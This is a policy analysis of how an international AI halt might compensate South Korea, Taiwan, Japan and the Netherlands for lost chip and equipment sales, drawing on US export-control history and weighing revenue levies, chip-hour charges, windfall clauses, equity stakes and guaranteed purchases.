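Turkey and Ukraine gave up fairly small trades, but since 2022 the United States has asked the companies and governments that would matter most in an AI halt to give up much larger sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. It didn't pay any of them for the lost sales. They complied partly because American law could reach them anyway, and partly because the AI boom gave them plenty of other customers, many of whom they would also lose in a halt.

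### What each government restricted

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make advanced chips, to China. It rarely grants these licences. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials lost sales at once and complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take those sales. American officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching rules, and the three governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023.

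| In force | Government | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No licence for ASML to ship extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China |
| September 2020 | United States | TSMC must stop supplying Huawei, the Chinese technology company |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines |
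| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for two older DUV models |
| November 2024 | United States | TSMC must stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers |
| December 2024 | United States | Licences for HBM sold to China, including by Korean companies |
| June 2025 | Taiwan | Licences for exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest foundry |

DUV machines print coarser patterns than EUV machines, but a chip maker can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing each wafer several times. The United States therefore wanted controls on both.

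The Netherlands and Japan wrote their own export controls, while South Korea mostly relied on American rules. The United States claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, and nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had threatened to apply this authority more widely to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The December 2024 American rules exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The United States mostly raised the penalty P in the earlier inequality and left the side payment S at zero.

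The United States also asked for restraint where it had no rule to enforce. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that, as China considered banning some purchases from Micron, the White House asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's Chinese customers. China imposed the ban that May, and a Korean trade official said the companies would decide for themselves.

### Sales to China rose before they fell

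ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the first two years of the controls, according to its annual reports.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

Chinese chip makers had good reason to buy early because the Dutch government announced its DUV rules in March 2023, six months before they took effect, and ASML could use its existing licences until the end of the year. In the last weeks of 2023 the government revoked some of those licences, reportedly after an American request.

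Stockpiling explains only part of the rise. ASML had been filling only about half of its Chinese orders because it couldn't build machines fast enough. When chip makers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML sent those machines to China. Many were older models that the rules still allowed.

Japanese suppliers saw the same rush. China provided under a quarter of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2023 and 44 percent the following year. The industry association SEMI estimates that spending on chip-making equipment in China rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024.

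In January 2024 ASML estimated that the controls would reduce its sales of machines to China by 10 to 15 percent. Based on its 2023 figures, that is €0.6 billion to €1 billion a year, or 2 to 4 percent of its total sales. The estimate excludes EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to China. ASML lost little from this at first, because it had more EUV orders than it could fill and sold the machines to TSMC and Samsung instead.

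TSMC replaced its lost business just as easily. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, yet by 2021 total revenue was nearly 50 percent higher because other customers wanted the capacity.

The controls affected the Korean chipmakers differently. SK Hynix sold most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Nvidia, so the rule restricting HBM exports to China cost it little. Samsung sold more to Chinese buyers, and it partly blamed export controls when its HBM sales fell in early 2025. In the second quarter of that year, its chip division's operating profit dropped to 0.4 trillion won from 6.5 trillion a year earlier, partly because of write-downs on chips it could no longer sell in China. A little over a year later, a chip boom had raised the division's quarterly profit above 100 trillion won.

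These cases are therefore weak evidence of what companies would accept in a halt, when no other buyer would want the same chips, but they are more useful for choosing a baseline for measuring lost sales. If ASML's sales to China fell to €6 billion a year, they would be €4.2 billion lower than in 2024 but €3.1 billion higher than in 2022. Negotiations over a halt could cause a similar rush to buy AI chips. A fund that used the final year before the halt as its baseline would then count these early purchases as normal annual revenue and pay suppliers to replace them. The rush would also leave more computing power in the world when the halt began.

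### Waivers, subsidies and what they were for

Samsung makes roughly 40 percent of its NAND, the memory used for storage, at a plant in Xi'an, China. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. The October 2022 rules could have cut both plants off from American tools and spare parts. Within days, the Commerce Department gave the companies a one-year waiver, which it made open-ended in October 2023.

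In August 2025 the department cancelled that arrangement from the end of the year. It said it would let the plants keep running but not expand or upgrade. In December it gave both companies annual licences for 2026, and TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant.

The waivers, which Korean diplomats worked hard to get, are the nearest thing to compensation in this history, but they only spared the companies a loss that the American rules would have caused. They reduced L in the inequality at no expense to the United States. An annual licence also lets Washington make demands every year.

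The companies did receive American money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip plants in the United States. The table shows the final grants of late 2024 and the investments the companies had promised by then.

| Company | American project | Grant | Promised investment | Grant as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Chip plants in Arizona | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |
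| Samsung | Chip plants in Texas | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 13% |
| SK Hynix | Packaging plant in Indiana | $458 million | $3.9 billion | 12% |

These grants paid companies to build in the United States. Intel and Micron received larger grants than Samsung, although the United States could control their exports without persuading an ally. ASML and Tokyo Electron gave up more direct sales to China than SK Hynix did, but received no comparable grants. A company that took a grant also had to agree not to expand its advanced chip production in China by more than 5 percent over ten years.

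Dutch taxpayers funded their government's €2.5 billion package for the Eindhoven region. The export controls may have made the government keener to please ASML, but the package did not compensate the company for lost sales to China.

In 2025 South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower American tariffs. A Korean government that had just made that promise would probably doubt an American offer to compensate it for a halt.

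The controls gave Korean memory makers some protection from Chinese competitors. In 2022 Apple was planning to buy memory from YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker, but dropped the plan as American restrictions tightened. Controls on equipment also slowed Chinese progress in HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix lost some Chinese customers, but this protection may be one reason they didn't resist the controls harder.

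### Fifteen percent for a licence

In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker AI chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, and the government offered no compensation. In July the Trump administration reversed the decision. In August the president announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would get licences if they gave the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China, and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

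The government was now charging for permission to export, whereas a compensation fund would pay for forgone sales. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that such "pay-to-export" deals weaken American leverage and make transfers of advanced technology seem normal. They also give the treasury a financial interest in approving sales. If a member of a halt earned a percentage of AI chip sales, it would similarly lose revenue whenever it enforced the rules.

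Lawyers objected mainly that the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied the constitutional ban to strike down a harbour charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of their cargo. The government could reply that the companies had agreed to the payment voluntarily. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious companies to bring a lawsuit, but they wanted the licences, so a court was unlikely to decide the question.

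The deal raised very little money. Later that August, no regulation had yet codified the 15 percent share, and Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in its latest quarter, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the following quarter (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million in sales of its equivalent chip to China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15 percent of that would be $58 million. It's unclear how much of either sum the government collected.

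### The H200 and a tariff of 25 percent

In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent share. This time the administration found a firmer legal basis. The chips are made in Taiwan, so the rules required them to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on their import. The Constitution allows import tariffs, but this one exempted chips that stayed in American data centres, so a critic could still call it an export tax in disguise.

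Nvidia received a licence for small quantities in February 2026, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

China was now the reluctant party. It approved imports case by case and wanted most of the chips its companies were allowed to buy kept outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that by late August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what the United States allowed each of them. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the tariff on those 20,000 chips would be $150 million. Nvidia said that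 H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, so the tariff on them was at most about $220 million.

On November 17 Nvidia said it would stop these sales altogether. A day earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

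The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter, so the forecast loss is 10 to 14 percent of a year's data-centre revenue at that rate. Nvidia expects no fall in its total revenue because it has unfilled orders for newer chips. As with ASML's EUV machines, the shortage lets the company give up a large market without losing much revenue.

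### Chinese suppliers behind the controls

Much of the leakage from the controls went to suppliers inside China. The table gives the revenue of three Chinese companies in billions of yuan, taken from their own accounts.

| Company | Product | 2022 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Chip-making equipment | 14.7 | 29.8 | 103% |
| AMEC | Etching and deposition machines | 4.7 | 9.1 | 91% |
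| CXMT | DRAM | 8.3 | 24.2 | 192% |

These companies would have grown even without the controls. China has subsidised chip makers through a national "Big Fund" since 2014, and the Chinese equipment market grew by about 75 percent in the same two years. If Naura had only kept pace with that market, its 2024 revenue would have been about 25.8 billion yuan. The other 4 billion yuan it earned (about $560 million) is a rough measure of its gain in market share. ASML alone sold nearly 20 times that amount to China that year, so leakage in equipment was still small two years after the controls began.

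The memory market changed faster. SK Hynix's revenue rose by about half between 2022 and 2024, while CXMT's nearly tripled from a low starting point. CXMT mainly makes ordinary DRAM, and the controls gave its foreign competitors more time in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

China responded to the controls by putting more money into its chip industry. The Big Fund raised another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, more than the United States set aside for CHIPS Act manufacturing grants. In June 2026 a group of Chinese chip companies launched a further fund of 3.91 billion yuan (Cao 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*).

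A lost market for AI chips can be hard to win back. When the United States reopened the trade in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government rejected most of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks the government would rather create demand for China's own chip industry than depend on better chips from Nvidia. By August, Chinese chips dominated the market, according to James. A supplier could therefore lose customers permanently during a halt of only a few years if a company outside the agreement serves them in the meantime. A compensation fund that stopped paying when the halt ended would not cover this loss.

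The controls also failed to keep banned chips from Chinese AI developers. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia chips that the United States bans from China, though some of that training may have taken place legally in other countries. Nvidia earned $7.9 billion from customers with headquarters in China between May and July 2026, at least $7 billion more than its H200 sales there. That figure covers all Nvidia products and doesn't show where they went, so it can't measure how many banned chips reached China. A compensation fund that relied on company accounts would have the same problem.

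China was outside the agreement when all this happened. A halt that included China would bind CXMT and Naura too, and no other country could easily replace the suppliers of advanced chips. If China later left the halt, it would have a much stronger chip industry than it had in 2022, partly because of these controls.

### Could Pax Silica carry the payments?

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its founding declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands joined in June, as IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports.

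On November 15 ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

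Pax Silica also plans to set up a fund. In March the State Department said it intended to put in $250 million of foreign aid and hoped private investors and state investment funds would add much more. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* gives the target as $4 trillion, two and a half times the world's foreign direct investment last year. Kuo, in *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund*, says the total could reach $1 trillion. The founding investors include SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi.

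Even the American share may not exist yet. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no records showing how much of the $250 million Congress has approved or the department has spent. The full amount would replace about five and a half hours of the profit that SK Hynix and Samsung could lose in a year.

A bigger fund of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because Temasek and Mubadala invest for a return, and a payment for lost HBM sales earns none. They might finance new industries in Korea or Taiwan after a halt, but that would take years, as in Kharkiv. The fund also exists to expand the supply chain that a halt would shrink.

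Other parts of Pax Silica look more useful. The State Department has tested a "concierge" service that helps members buy American AI chips quickly, according to Tom's Hardware. Under a halt, a similar service could reward members with access to chips for inference. The department also plans to spend up to $50 million on a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. This system might help inspectors follow AI chips from factory to data centre.

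But membership in Pax Silica isn't binding, and the group sets itself against China. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August Reuters obtained a draft American letter telling partner countries that they couldn't also join China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining both. China would have to be a member of any effective halt, and it would be very unlikely to let an American-run group that excludes it decide who gets paid. Pax Silica could still help American allies agree on their own shares before they negotiate with China.

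## Proposals to share income and access from permitted AI

Pax Silica has no money for lost chip sales, and none of the published plans for an AI halt appears to include a schedule of payments to South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands or Japan. Most of the plans offer members access to computing power or finished AI systems. Other papers propose sharing AI profits with the public. Some of these ideas could finance a compensation fund, but a 10 percent levy on the two leading AI developers would replace less than 3 percent of what the chip-producing economies could lose.

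### What the plans offer members

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States and China, as the first members of its Executive Council, would pay for its regular budget, but that money is for running the agreement. The draft mainly offers a chip-producing state permission to keep producing. Only members may run AI chip plants, and Scher and colleagues count being able to do so without a "protective response from other states" as a reason to join. Such responses range from sanctions to sabotage. Taiwan can already run its plants without facing them, so this permission would give it nothing new.

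The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, describes further incentives in a blog post. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs, and the founders would do much of the expensive early monitoring. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials and, if necessary, sanctions and visa bans. The team names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants but doesn't say what they would receive.

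Scher and colleagues do propose replacing the income of one group, former AI developers. The coalition would fund jobs for them in safer research, partly so that states outside the agreement would have to pay more to hire them. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the restricted research. Paying 20,000 of them $500,000 a year each would cost the coalition $10 billion a year. The proposal doesn't cover chip engineers, such as those at SK Hynix, who could reasonably object to being left out.

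Plan A gives suppliers even less say. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander writes that the relevant factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, then send inspectors. Chip sales would keep growing under Plan A, so suppliers might have little reason to object. But in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) also proposes studying an indefinite halt and international limits on the stock or supply of AI chips. Under those versions, the "client states" would lose a lot of money.

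Two other plans focus on the limits themselves. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year ban on building superintelligence and for a joint international laboratory. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and running systems at 10^20 FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do. Suppliers would probably lose less under Aguirre's caps than under MIRI's. Aguirre argues that tool AI can deliver most of what people want from the technology, but that benefit goes to AI users and would not replace a memory maker's lost chip sales.

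The idea of trading access for restraint goes back to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear power. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) applies it to AI, proposing that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop countries outside the group from undercutting it. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a penalty to this bargain by barring states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

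Research on international benefit sharing usually focuses on poorer countries. Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish between sharing resources such as chips, access to finished systems, and money. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, lists aims for sharing profits that include avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging nations and easing the burden of job losses. Korea and Taiwan are rich and lead the world in AI hardware, so their claim under the first aim would be weak. A coalition that promised to help poor countries and compensate chip makers from the same fund would have to choose between the two groups every year.

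### What AI developers earn

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), for a combined total of about $131 billion a year.

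These rates extrapolate recent sales over a full year, so they are higher than the revenue the companies have booked. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and Anthropic took in $17 billion. Four such quarters would total $108 billion for the two companies. The annualized rate is still reasonable for Anthropic, which is growing fast. But OpenAI's rate had not changed in two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

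A levy on profits would currently raise very little from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic told investors it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI is still far from profitable, and its adjusted losses have grown (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

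A halt could make both companies much more profitable because they would stop paying for frontier training. But the higher profits might not last long, because rivals would catch up to the same fixed limit and customers would have little reason to pay extra for one model over another. Revenue is a safer base for a levy than profit, at least in the first years.

### A 10 percent levy, divided by share of loss

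Suppose the coalition charges 10 percent on the $131 billion and divides the resulting $13.1 billion a year among four economies in proportion to their losses. If one economy loses L_i and all four together lose L, it receives

$13.1 billion × L_i / L

The losses in the table are rough estimates based on the examples in earlier sections. Korea's loss is the profit its two memory makers would lose if they returned to 2025 levels. Taiwan's assumes that TSMC loses a third of its orders for high-performance chips. The Dutch and Japanese figures assume that half of each country's lost equipment sales would have been income. The United States is left out because it would mainly pay compensation.

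| Economy | Annual loss | Share of total loss | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $400 billion | 85% | $11.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $40 billion | 9% | $1.1 billion |
| Japan | $20 billion | 4% | $0.6 billion |
| Netherlands | $10 billion | 2% | $0.3 billion |

Each economy recovers less than 3 cents for every dollar it loses. To cover the full $470 billion, the coalition would need a levy of 359 percent, or developers would need annual revenue of $4.7 trillion at the 10 percent rate. A higher rate would also drive away some customers. Even at 10 percent, if developers passed on the whole levy and customers bought 15 percent less, it would raise $11.1 billion instead of $13.1 billion.

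One advantage of dividing a fixed sum this way is that Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would have good reason to check Korea's figures. If Korea persuaded the fund that its loss was $500 billion, the payers would pay no more, but Taiwan's payment would fall by about 18 percent. The choice of baseline would matter even more to these three countries. If the fund decided that memory prices would have collapsed anyway and stopped counting Korea's loss, they would recover 19 cents per dollar lost.

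The levy's largest weakness is that it would raise the least money when suppliers need it most. Under slow joint scaling, AI revenue would grow quickly and suppliers would lose little. If governments dismantled the supply chain and retired the chips, suppliers would lose all their AI income and there would be almost no AI revenue to tax. The levy would also stop raising money wherever inspectors had to switch chips off.

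Even a milder halt might slow the growth of the levy. Anthropic warned in a filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026). RAND, an American research organisation, modelled one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which it can fully replace them. On average, annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher in the second. If both economies started at the same size and grew by 3 and 6.8 percent a year, the first would be about 30 percent smaller than the second after ten years.

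But the first economy would still have grown by 34 percent over those ten years, and the second depends on developers solving safety problems that remain unsolved. Companies would also keep the AI agents they already use during a halt. If revenue from permitted AI grew by 20 percent a year, the levy would raise twice as much in about four years. Korea's worst years would be over by then, so the fund would probably need to borrow against future receipts.

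### Charging for tokens or chips

A levy on developers' sales misses a lot of AI use. A company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own chips pays nothing to a developer, and more companies might do this once the paid models stopped improving. A sales levy can also tax the same work twice, when a software company buys AI from Anthropic and resells it as part of its own product. Value-added taxes avoid this by letting each seller deduct the tax its suppliers have already paid.

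The coalition could instead charge for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Auditors could send test queries to see whether a provider counts its tokens correctly, and inspect its servers if the numbers look wrong. But some tokens cost far more than others. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 2.5 percent to the price of a model that costs $20 per million, and 500 percent to the price of one that costs 10 cents.

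Chip-hours would be easier to count, as stamped sealskins were under the 1911 treaty, because inspectors would already be tracking AI chips in declared data centres. If the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 were busy 60 percent of the time, a charge of 20 cents an hour, or 10 percent of an assumed $2 rental price, would raise $21 billion a year. This is more than the sales levy would raise, partly because the charge would also cover Google, Meta and companies that run their own models.

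Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, objects that taxing computing power discourages the investment that makes AI cheap and widely available. Albrecht would let people build as many data centres as they like and tax what they earn. This is a good argument in normal times, but under an output cap the treaty already limits the number of new chips, so the tax would mostly reduce the rent their owners collect. If a halt limited only training, Albrecht's objection would still apply.

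Another problem with the chip charge is that buyers of new chips would take it into account. At the same rate of use, 20 cents an hour adds up to about $5,300 over five years, and an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Buyers would offer up to $5,300 less per chip, and Nvidia would try to pass part of that cut on to TSMC and SK Hynix. The fund would then collect part of its money from the companies it was trying to help. Charging only for chips installed before the halt would avoid this, but the receipts would shrink as those chips wore out.

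### A share of very large profits

O'Keefe and five colleagues made the best-known proposal for sharing AI profits in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). An AI company would promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, defined as those it could earn only through fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The promise costs a company little when it doesn't yet expect to earn that much. *Democratising AI* presents the clause as a middle way, because ordinary taxes might not capture enough of a monopoly's profits.

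A longer version of the proposal includes an example schedule that works like income tax brackets. It measures profits against gross world product, the combined output of all countries, now about $120 trillion a year.

| Part of a company's annual profit | Share of gross world product | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1–1% | 1% |
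| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1–10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing today. At their latest quarterly rates, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year and would owe $1.4 billion, while SK Hynix earns about $250 billion and would owe $1.3 billion. Neither is the kind of AI developer the clause is meant for, but suppliers have so far made the largest profits from the AI boom. A company would need about $3.1 trillion in annual profit to owe $400 billion, enough to cover Korea's loss for a year.

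A halt is meant to prevent the breakthroughs that could produce such profits, so the profit-sharing clause would probably pay nothing while the halt lasted. Developers could still use it to pledge a share of their later profits to the countries that had given up chip sales. Those countries could then expect to benefit if development resumed safely, but the pledge would not help a government such as South Korea's balance next year's budget.

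Governments could also tax the suppliers' profits. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the OECD's 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies by setting a higher minimum for the most profitable ones. An extra 10 percentage points on Nvidia's profits alone would raise at least $26 billion a year if those profits continued at their latest rate. But an output cap would sharply reduce Nvidia's profits just when Korea's and Taiwan's losses were largest.

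The Windfall Trust says such a tax needs global coordination, which looks difficult at the moment. In January 2026 the US government won agreement from more than 140 countries to exempt US-based multinationals from the main parts of the existing minimum tax, which is lower than the AI tax would be. The companies most likely to owe the AI tax are also American.

### Shares in AI companies or a joint project

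In April 2026 Sam Altman published a 13-page plan for a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). He has also discussed giving up a stake in OpenAI (Scott Stanford, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*), and the American government already owns 10 percent of Intel. These proposals are for Americans, but a coalition could give shares to chip-producing states in the same way. A country with 5 percent of a company would get 5 percent of its dividends and could sell the shares.

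OpenAI has been seeking investment at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. At that valuation, a 10 percent stake would be worth $125 billion, less than four months of Korea's possible losses. The stake would pay no dividends while OpenAI was losing money. A halt would also lower the stake's value, since investors are paying for growth. If the value fell by 60 percent before Korea could sell, the stake would be worth $50 billion.

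States could also jointly own a new AI project. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training through a public-private partnership. Intelsat, the international satellite network founded in 1964, offers a possible model for dividing the income. Member countries came to hold shares roughly in proportion to their use of the network and received a return on their investment.

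That formula would suit big users of AI better than countries that make the chips, so a joint AI project might have to reserve some shares for suppliers. During a halt the project could sell only permitted AI, so its shares would mainly be a claim on income after the halt. Payers might like this because they could hand out shares now without raising taxes, but recipients couldn't count on the shares being worth much.

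### Guaranteed purchases

Korea and Taiwan sell hardware, so they might prefer orders to shares. A guaranteed market can also last longer than a grant, as Turkey's reserved share of American opium imports has. Economists call a promise to buy something at a set price an advance market commitment, and Michael Kremer did much to develop the idea for vaccines. In 2009 donors put up $1.5 billion to buy a pneumonia vaccine for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply and no more than $3.50 after that.

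A chip guarantee could pay suppliers the difference between an agreed price and the market price:

payment = quantity × (guaranteed price − market price)

At their latest rates, Korea's two memory makers have chip revenue of about $750 billion a year. Suppose a halt cuts the market price to a fifth of the present price, and the coalition guarantees half the present price for a quarter of their output. The coalition would pay the difference, 30 percent of the present price, on that share of output, or about $56 billion a year. That is more than four times what the 10 percent levy would raise, and the two companies would still lose most of their profit.

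Buying finished AI chips would be a poor way to help Korea. Nvidia would keep more than half of each dollar as profit, and TSMC and the memory makers would share the rest with everyone else. The purchases could also make the halt less safe. Larsen discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would leave a lot of "dry tinder", meaning computing power that developers could quickly switch to dangerous research if the rules broke down. A fund that bought AI chips to support their makers would add to that stock, which MIRI's output cap is supposed to prevent.

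The coalition could avoid this by guaranteeing sales of ordinary memory and phone or computer processors, which members could trade freely under MIRI's draft. It would then have to find a use for these chips. In the 1980s, guaranteed prices for dairy farmers left European governments with more than a million tons of unsold butter. The coalition could give cheap computers to schools and clinics in poorer member states. This would help both groups of countries, although each free computer might replace one that somebody would have bought.

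### What access is worth to a country that sells the hardware

Access to computing power costs less to provide than cash, and it could give some countries a good reason to join the coalition. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States support access to useful AI applications so that other countries have less desire for frontier computing of their own. The same approach could work well in a halt. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a poor country that received 10,000 of them would get about $175 million worth of computing a year, which it might have no other way to obtain.

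Korea would gain much less from the same offer. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply over 260,000 AI chips to the Korean government and Korean companies, so Korea can already buy what it needs. Free use of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be worth $8.8 billion a year, about 2 percent of the profit Korea's memory makers could lose. The benefit would also go to companies other than the memory makers.

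One reply is that access to AI services matters more once outsiders can't get it. Hyundai and Samsung's phone business would suffer if Korea stayed out and lost access. But this penalty works only if the coalition would enforce it, and if the coalition refused to sell chips to Korea, Korea would probably stop selling it memory. A better reply is to offer access to things hardware makers need, such as a guaranteed supply of ASML machines for TSMC.

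Sharing access also carries risks. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. A state could likewise accept a large computing cluster for medical research and later use it for forbidden training. The coalition could reduce this risk by keeping the chips in monitored data centres and giving members only remote access.

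### A stake in looser rules

Any fund that takes a percentage of AI revenue gives its recipients a reason to want more AI. Suppose members disagree over whether a more capable new system counts as permitted AI, and approving it would add $50 billion a year to developers' revenue. Under the 10 percent levy, the fund would gain $5 billion a year, and Korea would receive $4.3 billion of that. Officials judging the system's safety would know how much money approval would bring.

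This new temptation would be small compared with the one chip-making countries already have. Korea, for example, could regain up to $400 billion a year if the halt ended, with or without a levy. The larger danger is that the levy would give a financial interest in loosening the halt to countries that had none before, such as poor members that receive a share of the money. Inspectors could also gain this interest if the levy paid their salaries.

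The coalition could remove much of this incentive by setting the payments in advance and adjusting the rate. If the fund needs $13.1 billion and developers take in $131 billion, the rate is 10 percent. If approving the new system raises their revenue to $181 billion, the rate falls to 7.2 percent and Korea receives no more than before. Developers would benefit from the lower rate, but they already want approval. The incentive is harder to remove with shares, because a state that owned part of OpenAI would make the most money if frontier training resumed, and so would gain from ending the halt early.

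### When the payers stop paying

A promise to share profits can change, as OpenAI's did. When the company took outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Those shares may turn out to be worth more or less than the original promise, but the people who might have gained from that promise had no vote on changing it.

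Governments could bind companies more tightly by writing the levy into law, but they could later repeal it. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council might be able to switch chips off remotely if it couldn't verify that their owners were following the rules. The treaty could extend that power to chips whose owners hadn't paid. But the United States and China would control its use, and the companies that owed the most would be American or Chinese.

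A recipient would also find it hard to leave. Under the MIRI team's proposal, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters and any other assets that could help build superintelligence. If those assets include chip plants, Taiwan could lose its payments and then have to choose between staying in the agreement unpaid and dismantling TSMC's most valuable factories. Taiwan would be unwise to sign without an exception for when payments stop.

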